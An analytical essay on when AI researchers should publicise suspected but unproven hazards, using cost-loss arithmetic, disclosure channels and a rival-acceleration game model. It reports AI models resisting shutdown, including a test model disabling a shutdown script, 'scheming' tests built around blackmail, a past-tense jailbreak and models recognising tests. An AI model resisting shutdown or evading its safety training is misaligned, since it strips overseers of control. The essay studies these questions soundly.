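# How AI researchers should publicise hazards of their work that are not yet established

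## What an unestablished hazard is, and the ways of making one public

People who build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often see signs of a danger before they can show it is real. They have to decide whether to tell anyone, whom to tell and how much to say. Staying silent can leave others exposed to a harm they could have prepared for, but a false warning can lead to costly, unnecessary precautions and make the next warning harder to believe.

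Suppose a researcher at an AI company is testing a model three weeks before its release. The test gives the model a long task in a simulated office, then tells it that a technician is about to shut it down. In 6 runs out of 100, the model disables the shutdown script and carries on working. The researcher rewrites the instructions to put shutdown plainly ahead of the task, and the count drops to 1. The result may be an artefact of ambiguous wording, or the new wording may hide a tendency that will return in an untested setting, and a proper follow-up would take three months.

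Researchers disagree about results of this kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reanalyses the most comprehensive study of whether AI systems resist being switched off, in which Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems do so in some situations. The reanalysis accepts this conclusion but adds that most of the results for twelve of the models look more like evidence against widespread resistance, and that clearer instructions may weaken the effect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) goes further, comparing research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. It argues that many experimenters write elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to draw out bad behaviour, such as a chance to blackmail an employee over an affair, and then report that behaviour as a discovery. It suggests testing whether models waver between contradictory instructions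 under a more innocuous cover story, which the researcher above could do before speaking up. Still, an effect that appears only under odd wording is real, and users often give models oddly worded instructions.

### Whether, how likely and when

An unestablished hazard is a possible harm for which there is some evidence or argument, but not enough for informed experts to agree that it is real or how large it is. Safety engineers usually want more than that before they call something a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. For an unestablished hazard, at least one of those quantities is missing or in dispute. The paper also finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI in general, so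 the category of unestablished hazards is large.

It helps to separate three uncertainties: whether the harm can happen at all, how likely it is, and when it might come. Evidence about one is often presented as evidence about another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* distinguishes three claims that a reader of an alarming headline could easily confuse: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will unless people intervene substantially, and that some future systems will probably resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. A laboratory result like the one above bears directly on the first claim and only loosely on the last, and a careful warning would make clear which claim the result supports.

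Experts who agree that a harm is possible can still disagree about when it might happen. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts thought the more severe dangers were decades away while others expected them within a few years. Even a distant harm may not leave researchers much time to stay quiet and gather evidence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read once they were able to, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. An attack that becomes practical only years from now can therefore expose a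 message intercepted today.

### Four outcomes

Leaving degrees aside, the researcher either warns or stays silent, and the harm either comes or does not.

| | The harm occurs | The harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning: people had a chance to prepare | False alarm: people may have paid for precautions they did not need |
| **Silence** | Miss: people met the harm unprepared | Uneventful silence: nobody paid anything |

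A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not then occur. A miss is a harm that occurs after those who suspected it said nothing. Both terms describe outcomes, which don't settle whether the decision was good. Suppose ten unrelated findings each have a one in ten chance of pointing to a serious harm. Someone who warns about all ten should expect about nine false alarms. If the one real harm would do far more damage than nine rounds of needless precaution, all ten warnings were justified, including the false alarms. The warning threshold is how high the chance of harm has to be before a warning is expected to do more good than silence. It depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

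Onlookers rarely reason this way afterwards. They tend towards outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. The person who gave nine justified false alarms may then lose credibility, so that later warnings get less attention or trust because an earlier one looked wrong. Outcome bias also protects a researcher who hid a strong warning sign but whose model happened to do no damage, because no one asks questions.

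The top right cell includes warnings that worked, because people listened and prevented the harm, as well as warnings about hazards that were never real. If companies and governments replace the weak cryptography in time and no attacker ever exploits it, the warnings of December 2026 will look from the outside much like false alarms. Any count of past false alarms probably includes some of these successes, and it is often impossible to say how many.

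### The channels, from private to public

Whoever decides to speak can choose among at least eight channels, and can use several in turn.

| Channel | Who hears it | What it costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Colleagues, managers, perhaps the board or an embedded evaluator | Friction with whoever wants to release on time |
| Report to government | A small number of officials | Control over what happens next; possible legal trouble |
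| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can fix the weakness, then the public | Months of waiting; credit, if someone else publishes first |
| Paper or system card | Researchers, journalists, rival companies | Open criticism of the methods; useful information given to rivals |
| Press statement | The general public and investors | Reputation, if the hazard shrinks on inspection |
| Open letter | The public and politicians | A share of the blame for wording that others chose |
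| Public resignation | The public and former colleagues | Salary, influence inside the company and access to the evidence |
| Voluntary pause | Rivals, customers and investors, and the public if the company announces it | Revenue and a place in the race |

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with employee-like access to an AI company. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks. A voluntary pause is when people stop a line of their own work without being legally required to. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The order of the table is only rough, since a leaked internal report can reach more people than a press statement, and a company can pause without telling anyone.

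Errors do little harm in the private channels. If the shutdown result turns out to be an artefact, an internal report will have taken up a few days of some colleagues' time. But any response depends on the recipient, and outsiders may never learn that there was a warning. Companies' promises to pass such information on are often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' plans for managing severe risks, gave one company half marks for its commitment to share information with governments and peers, because the text relied on phrases like "may" and "aim to". *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed.

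*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. In favour of wider disclosure, the paper notes that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But the mines were disclosing injuries that had already happened, and a suspected hazard is harder to put in a filing and harder for readers to interpret.

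Coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, is a middle course between private and public channels. The finder of a weakness first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public later or in less detail. The practice exists because of information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information, for example to people who would misuse it. A related idea is staged release, making a model or finding available in steps so that people can look for harm before the next step. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a similar sequence for facts about models that companies use only internally, in which auditors and regulators learn some details at once and the public learns them after a short delay. The delay is suggested partly because rivals may speed up their own work if they learn how much computing power a competitor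 has moved to internal research.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants favoured sharing general lessons widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. They also pointed out that someone who describes a danger before a remedy exists may face legal or reputational consequences, a problem that coordinated disclosure does not solve. Some proposed safe-harbour rules to protect people who come forward early.

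The cryptography findings of late 2026 passed through several of these channels within days. In July, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic had said it was unresolved how researchers, companies and governments should respond if a model found a flaw in a cryptographic system protecting critical infrastructure. On 30 November the company published a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that those cryptographers judged the method to need far more computing power than existing attacks that were already impractical. On 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately because of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. It did not name the companies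 or algorithms. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

Readers could not tell how these messages fitted together. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was, and cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in security companies soared. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed the weaknesses and said these were unrelated to the result of 30 November, but withheld their methods. Telling the government first was sensible, since publishing the details could have helped attackers. The trouble came when the public knew that something was wrong but could not judge how serious it was. People who must withhold details can still say which systems are unaffected, but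 the companies did so only in the last of these messages.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the researcher's problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may impose ineffective or harmful measures, which can become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to those risks in the meantime.

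A hazard may stay unestablished even after months of honest testing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what they do in the world. Some tests measure the wrong thing, as when a model reaches the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Others miss faults that appear only in use. In one study, models tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing false beliefs 10 to 30 percentage points more often, though their test scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Nobody can list every way a model might fail in advance. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense got around some models' safety training. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use.

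Developers have sometimes taken precautions against an unestablished hazard while still releasing the model. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that these would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. If the concern was unfounded, the false alarm did fairly little harm, since it led only to some unnecessary safeguards.

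The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) put the problem more starkly: policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time it is clear they may have missed the chance to act. It leaves out the other half of the dilemma, the downside of acting on a danger that proves small. It is also a less independent confirmation than it appears, because Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN panel (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

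The dilemma is somewhat different for a researcher than for a government. Publishing a result can prompt others to repeat the test and so produce the missing evidence, whereas a law made on weak evidence binds people whether or not the evidence improves. This is a reason for researchers to speak earlier than a government would legislate, at least where the details would not help an attacker and the researcher is candid about the doubts.

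### Speakers with a stake in the answer

The people best placed to notice a hazard in AI mostly work for companies that gain or lose by what those people say. Bengio and colleagues observe that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use, and that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about problems in training and results of internal tests. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

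Companies have incentives both to report dangers and to keep quiet about them. A company that reports a danger may delay its product, invite regulation or lose customers to a less cautious rival. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said in September 2026 that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say that they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. But a warning also advertises how powerful the product is, and some critics dismiss such warnings as criti-hype, criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to promote it. A speaker with an interest may still be right, but the interest means that outsiders have to look for something they can check.

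In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI say that they told the government promptly, but that they will not publish exactly when they made the discoveries. This leaves readers little with which to check the claim. The companies also cite a prominent cryptographer, Shafi Goldwasser, for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. That may well be right, but a company that wants to continue its research would also want it to be true.

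## When a warning is worth the risk of being wrong

Like AI researchers, weather forecasters must decide whether to warn of a danger that may not arrive. Since the 1920s, meteorologists have analysed this decision by comparing the cost of precautions with the loss those precautions would prevent. The same method gives a first estimate of how likely an AI hazard must be to justify a warning.

### The cost-loss rule

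Suppose a researcher thinks there is a probability p that a harm will occur. If the researcher warns and people take precautions, they pay a cost C whether or not the danger was real. If the researcher stays silent, they pay nothing when the danger was unreal and suffer a loss L when it was real, so the expected loss is p × L. Warning is cheaper on average when C is smaller than p × L, which is the same as

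p > C / L

Suppose a hazard would cause $1,000 billion of damage, and delaying several models would prevent all of it at a cost of $10 billion. The delay is worth its cost if the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 1%. If the delay would prevent only half the damage, that threshold rises to 2%, because only the damage averted counts.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. At that threshold up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped believing him after two or three.

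If ten independent warnings each have a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that none does is 0.95^10, or about 60%. On the figures above, ten rounds of precautions cost $100 billion and avert $500 billion of damage on average. But about six times out of ten, onlookers would see $100 billion spent and no harm. If the warnings share an assumption about what models will soon be able to do, they may all be wrong together, and the chance of ten false alarms rises towards 95%.

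In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers decide after the first warning with no wolf that the boy is an alarmist, and nobody comes on the third day, when there is a wolf. One failure is far too little evidence for that conclusion. If an honest boy's 5% warnings come true 5% of the time and an alarmist's come true only 0.5% of the time, the honest boy has a 60% chance of ten failures in a row, and the alarmist has a 95% chance. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after ten failures, put the chance that the boy is an alarmist at about 61%. It would take about fifty straight failures to make the odds ten to one that he is an alarmist.

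Unfortunately, a real alarmist can use the same arithmetic to excuse false alarms for just as long. One reader of the parable pointed out that a boy who warns of a wolf whenever he puts the chance above 5% is like an oversensitive car alarm, which people understandably ignore. Anyone who justifies a warning with this arithmetic has to state the probability they assign to the hazard, such as the boy's 5%.

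### What a false alarm does to the next warning

The simple rule assumes that people always act on a warning and that a false alarm wastes only the precautions. To relax this, let r be the chance that people heed the warning, V the value of the warnings that the speaker may need to give in future, and d the share of V that a false alarm destroys. The credibility cost is then dV. Silence still has an expected cost of pL, while the expected cost of warning is

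rC + (1 − r)pL + (1 − p)dV

People pay for precautions only if they heed the warning, they suffer the harm anyway if they ignore it, and the speaker loses credibility if no harm comes. Setting this sum below pL and rearranging gives

p > (rC + dV) / (rL + dV)

If people are certain to heed the warning (r = 1) and a false alarm destroys $20 billion of future value, the threshold is 30/1,020, or about 2.9%, nearly three times the simple rule's 1%.

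The chance of being heeded (r) matters only because of the credibility cost (dV). If dV is zero, r cancels out and the threshold returns to C/L, because a warning that everyone ignores does neither good nor damage. If dV is $20 billion, someone with a one in ten chance of being heeded faces a threshold of 17.5%. An unknown researcher therefore has a good reason to find a better-known ally before going public.

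The share d may be small. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

Silence can cost trust too. If the harm occurs and people learn that a company knew about the hazard, they may stop believing its later statements. Let s be the share of V that the company loses in that case. The expected cost of silence becomes pL + psV, and the threshold becomes

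p > (rC + dV) / (rL + dV + sV)

If sV is $200 billion and r is again 1, the threshold falls only slightly, from 2.9% to about 2.5%. Concealment in this case destroys ten times as much trust as a false alarm, but the $1,000 billion loss already makes up most of the sum. For the researcher with a one in ten chance of being heeded, the threshold falls much further, from 17.5% to 6.6%.

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured V, and the formula leaves out how rival companies react to a warning. It also includes no gain in credibility for a speaker who turns out to be right, which is probably too pessimistic.

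Roulston and Smith model the loss of credibility differently and get a much higher threshold. They assume that people become less willing to act when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. If C/L is 1% and the audience is only mildly intolerant of false alarms, their formula implies that about 40% of people would act if the forecaster warned at 1%, and about 79% would act if the forecaster waited for 30%. When forecasts of high and low probability are about equally common, the best threshold rises to about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. The formula above would give a 30% threshold only if a false alarm destroyed about $414 billion of future value.

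The two results differ mainly because forecasters issue warnings repeatedly, so a drop in compliance makes all of them less effective. An institute that publishes alarming test results every month is in a similar position, but a researcher who gives one or two serious warnings in a career is not. Roulston and Smith also find that raising the threshold for a warning saves less than 5% of the average cost when the event is rare and the audience is very intolerant of false alarms. Such people act only on near-certain forecasts, which forecasters of rare events can seldom give. Someone warning about the gravest AI hazards is probably closer to this situation, so holding back weak warnings to save credibility may achieve less than it seems to.

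The formulas also leave out the option of warning later. If a researcher puts the chance of harm at 5%, it is above the 2.9% threshold, but a follow-up test might be able to show whether the hazard is real. Warning at once costs $29 billion on average, from $10 billion in precautions and a 95% chance of losing $20 billion in credibility. Waiting for the test costs only about $5.5 billion on average if a real hazard has a one in ten chance of causing the harm before the test is finished. That chance would have to reach about 58% before waiting cost as much as warning at once.

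In the shutdown example from the previous section, the follow-up takes three months and the release is three weeks away. Waiting carries little risk only if the company delays the release, and the researcher can't get a delay without telling somebody inside the company.

### How much evidence is enough

A researcher makes many choices before having a probability to put into a formula. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that these choices depend partly on ethics. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be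 that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the idea from that final decision to the earlier stages of research. Its main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, in which Dow Chemical toxicologists fed rats different doses for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the slides of the female rats' livers. Pathologists examined the slides in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority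 vote.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxins look safer than they may be, and one who calls every borderline growth cancerous will make them look more dangerous than they may be. The usual remedy is to hide which animals received which dose, but this did not fully work here because the higher doses left visible signs of liver damage. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which error would be worse, since they could foresee that one would lead to lax regulation and the other to needless expense. She thinks values bear on how much risk of each error to accept, but may not settle what is true.

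AI tests leave similar room for judgment. Someone reading the transcripts of a shutdown test has to decide whether a model that asks the technician to wait counts as resisting. Test designers also have to decide how cautious to be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to assess whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It says that cautious assumptions can make up for uncertain figures, but that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

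Unlike toxicologists, AI researchers can usually enlarge a test at little expense. The dioxin study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, and a study of 200 rats costs about $3 million. If a model resists shutdown in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has a 61% chance of missing the behaviour, but 300 runs reduce that chance to 5%. More runs reduce both false positives and false negatives, so the researcher has less need to choose between them. Much of the dispute over such tests is about whether a staged office resembles a real one, which more runs do not show.

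### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Perhaps researchers can avoid judging whether a warning is worth the risk of being wrong by reporting how likely a harm is and letting others decide what to do. Jeffrey defended this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might be meant for children or for pet monkeys. A doctor needs to be surer than a vet that the vaccine contains no live virus, so a single verdict of "safe" can't suit both. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the same probability and let each decide. Roulston and Smith recommend the same to weather forecasters, because a warning without a probability depends on hidden assumptions about what precautions cost listeners and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

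Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 6% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 6%, and so has still decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view and admitted that these difficulties might defeat it.

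*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can avoid the problem because they need not give a probability if they don't have a good one. They can give a range, say what follows under each of several assumptions, or say that they do not know. Betz cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists hardly understand the process and should say so. As their knowledge improves, they may give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and only near the top of the scale a probability. Douglas had objected that someone must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, when the remaining doubt has no practical importance.

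Dressel argues in *Inductive risk* (2022) that the possibility of error does not force an ideal reasoner to make value judgments. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments must make them for practical reasons. Both could be right, since no adviser is an ideal reasoner.

Betz's advice helps researchers word a warning, but not decide whether to give one. "It is possible that this model will resist shutdown" is a very secure claim, but a researcher could say something similar about hundreds of other faults. By publishing that sentence and not the others, the researcher tells the public that this fault deserves attention. The researcher can leave the choice of precautions to other people, but whoever has the evidence still has to decide whether to speak.

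Jeffrey's advice faces a further difficulty in AI, where experts dispute the probabilities themselves. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past storms. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people would take the figure for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

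Surveys give Gold some support. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. The audience at the Harvard event that the paper studied gave a median of about 50% beforehand, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimates of eleven well-known figures, which range from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist. Some of them mean extinction by "doom", and others mean a permanent loss of human control.

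*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts' answers about future AI can change substantially with the wording of the question. Their answers about extinction have been steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But people can agree on a number and all be wrong, and a steady median doesn't make up for the missing track record.

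Still, it would be an overreaction to stop giving numbers. Without them, listeners have to guess what "a serious risk" means, and their guesses may range from 1% to 90%. Numbers are also more useful when the question is narrower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from mid-2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record on other questions) gave it 70%. Medians can hide wide disagreement, but people will at least be able to check whether such an event happened.

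Disagreement about a probability also matters less than it seems when everyone is on the same side of the threshold. Ten of the eleven people listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* put the chance of doom at 10% or more. All ten would support a precaution worth taking at a 3% chance or higher, but they would split roughly in half over one worth taking only at 30% or higher. The list is hardly a fair sample, and many of the ten are known for their warnings. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems might be able to suffer, describes the harder case in which we can't tell which side of a threshold the probability is on, so the threshold gives us no guidance.

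A researcher can still help listeners by giving a range with the reasons for it, and by saying which result would change it.

### The precautionary principle

Some lawyers and environmentalists prefer a rule that works without an agreed probability, and they appeal to the precautionary principle. In its weak form, which the countries at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio adopted, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls this a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. In a strong form, regulators should prohibit an activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

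Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a new technology may prevent accidents, but it also denies people any cures or safety improvements the technology would have brought. Followed consistently, the principle would forbid both the technology and the ban. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains, so a possible accident worries them more than a medicine that is never developed.

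Researchers cannot follow a rule against every action that might cause serious harm when both publishing a warning and withholding it carry that risk. For example, publishing a weakness in encryption may help attackers, but concealing it may leave people unprotected.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form neither requires the removal of all risk nor ignores trade-offs. He argues that it mainly shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to study the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt. This is attractive for AI, since developers have far better access to their models than outsiders do. But it doesn't settle how much proof of safety is enough, which is Rudner's problem with the burden reversed. Clarke, in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, doubts that any version succeeds,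 because the weak ones differ little from cost-benefit analysis and the strong ones lead to paradox.

Minimax, a related rule from statistics that Jeffrey discusses, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example above, the worst outcome of warning is a false alarm that costs $30 billion, and the worst outcome of silence is a loss of $1,000 billion. Minimax therefore favours warning even if the chance of harm is one in a billion. Jeffrey points out that people who follow the rule act as if nature were trying to hurt them. He accepts that extreme caution is sometimes right but says we lack an account of when it is.

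A warning may be worth the risk of being wrong when the possible harm is catastrophic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, notes that even Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. He still wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective measures.

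Sunstein's most useful suggestion for someone deciding whether to warn is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and regulation would need stronger evidence still. The cost-loss rule supports a similar ordering. Suppose an internal follow-up costs $100,000 and has one chance in a thousand of averting the $1,000 billion loss. It is worth doing if the chance of harm is above one in ten thousand, whereas spending $10 billion on precautions would require a 1% chance. A researcher may therefore be right to report a result internally on evidence that would not justify a press conference.

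### Values that people do not share

Using any of these formulas requires values for p, L and V, and the disputes over AI are largely about those values. The table shows how much the threshold changes with the loss, assuming that precautions still cost $10 billion and that people are certain to heed the warning.

| Loss averted (L) | Simple rule | False alarm costs $20 billion in credibility | Concealment also costs $200 billion in trust |
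|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | 25% | 9.4% |
| $1,000 billion | 1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Credibility matters most for the smaller harms. For the largest loss, even a large error in V would hardly affect the decision, so a researcher who fears a catastrophe shouldn't spend long worrying about reputation. Two people who agree on the evidence and on p can still disagree about whether to warn because they put L in different rows.

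Expected harm is even harder to calculate when the hazard is human extinction. Some people would count extinction as a loss so large that almost any probability of it justifies almost any precaution, while others think that conclusion proves the reasoning is flawed. The calculation also can't include the trust that is lost when a concealed hazard causes harm, because no one would survive.

The downsides of precautions are also in dispute. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. Some of the large minority who did not may think the danger is small, while others may think it is real but doesn't justify the delay. A single survey answer can't distinguish these views.

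V is the hardest of the three to define because it is unclear whose future warnings it should include. A false alarm from one laboratory may make the public doubt every other laboratory, and the one that raised it bears only part of that damage. L raises the same problem. A company that would pay the whole $10 billion for a delay, but would bear only $50 billion of a $1,000 billion disaster, has a private threshold of 20%. For everyone else the threshold is still 1%. At probabilities between 1% and 20%, the company can honestly conclude that silence is better for itself, even though the public would want to know.

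## How rivals and other researchers change the effect of a warning

Under the cost-loss rule, listeners either take precautions or don't. But a warning about a frontier model also reaches rival laboratories, which may respond by working faster. Other researchers may also know about the hazard, and any of them can publish it whatever the rest decide. Economists and philosophers have modelled both problems. Their conclusions rest on assumptions about how laboratories and researchers behave, not on measurements of that behaviour.

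### What a true warning gives away

A warning can create an information hazard even if it contains no instructions. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts these hazards partly by what the listener learns. Data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea can be dangerous even without details, because a country that knows somebody has built a nuclear bomb also knows that it can be done. Discussing familiar facts can make them more dangerous too. Someone who wants to cause harm has countless methods to choose from, and a public debate about a country's worst weaknesses helps them choose. A statement can also reveal something about the speaker, which Bostrom calls a signaling hazard.

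Withholding details mainly reduces the risk that someone will misuse those details. When Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods for attacking cryptography in December 2026, they still revealed to attackers that the weaknesses existed and gave rivals some idea of what their unreleased models could do.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, since ignorance has dangers too, and these are often greater. He adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable. But his paper catalogues harms without estimating how common they are, so researchers can't use it to decide whether to publish.

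### When a warning makes a rival speed up

Suppose a laboratory finds solid evidence that its new model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can fix the software. But a rival may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, and start its own next training run sooner.

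*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this as a game between two laboratories. The laboratory with the evidence knows how advanced its own project is, but its rival does not. Reporting lowers that laboratory's payoff by k, for example because it has to check the result and remove details that would help attackers. k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. (Here C is the largest possible value of k, not the cost of precautions as in the previous section.) The laboratory gains b from a warning, partly because defenders make an accident less likely and partly because somebody may reward it for speaking. If the rival accelerates, the laboratory loses K_H if its project is advanced, and a smaller amount, K_L, if it is less advanced, because it then has less of a lead to protect.

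Let x be the chance that a warning makes the rival accelerate. A laboratory warns when its reporting cost is lower than the benefit minus the loss it expects from the rival's response. The share of hazards reported is therefore

(b − K_H x) / C for an advanced laboratory

(b − K_L x) / C for a less advanced one

Since K_H is larger than K_L, advanced laboratories stay silent more often, even when their evidence is equally strong.

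The rival learns two things from a warning. It learns that the hazard is real, which makes rushing riskier for the rival as well, and it gets a hint that the sender is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. Let q be the share of laboratories with such evidence that are advanced, and let u be how sure the rival must be that the sender is advanced before accelerating pays. If q is no greater than u, the rival never accelerates. If q is greater, Ding shows that

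x = b / b†, up to a maximum of 1, where b† = K_H + (1 − q) u (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

If K_L = 1, K_H = 2, q = 0.6, u = 0.4 and C = 5, then b† is 2.8. If the benefit of reporting is 1.4, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. In this example, advanced laboratories report 8% of the hazards they find and other laboratories report 18%.

The rival accelerates only half the time because neither always accelerating nor never accelerating would last. If it never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report 28% of their hazards. Advanced laboratories would then send 60% of the warnings, and the rival would gain by accelerating. If it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would stop reporting, and the rival would be accelerating to catch laboratories with only a small lead. When it accelerates half the time, advanced laboratories send 40% of the warnings, the share at which the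 rival does equally well whether or not it accelerates.

Suppose a government wants more warnings and offers a reward that raises b from 1.4 to 2.1. The table compares the effect of this reward with that of a policy that leaves b at 1.4 but also lets laboratories report confidentially for a slightly smaller benefit of 1.2.

| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 | b = 1.4, with a confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
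| Hazards that advanced laboratories report | 8% | 12% | 24%, about half of them confidentially |
| Hazards that other laboratories report | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 75% | 10% |
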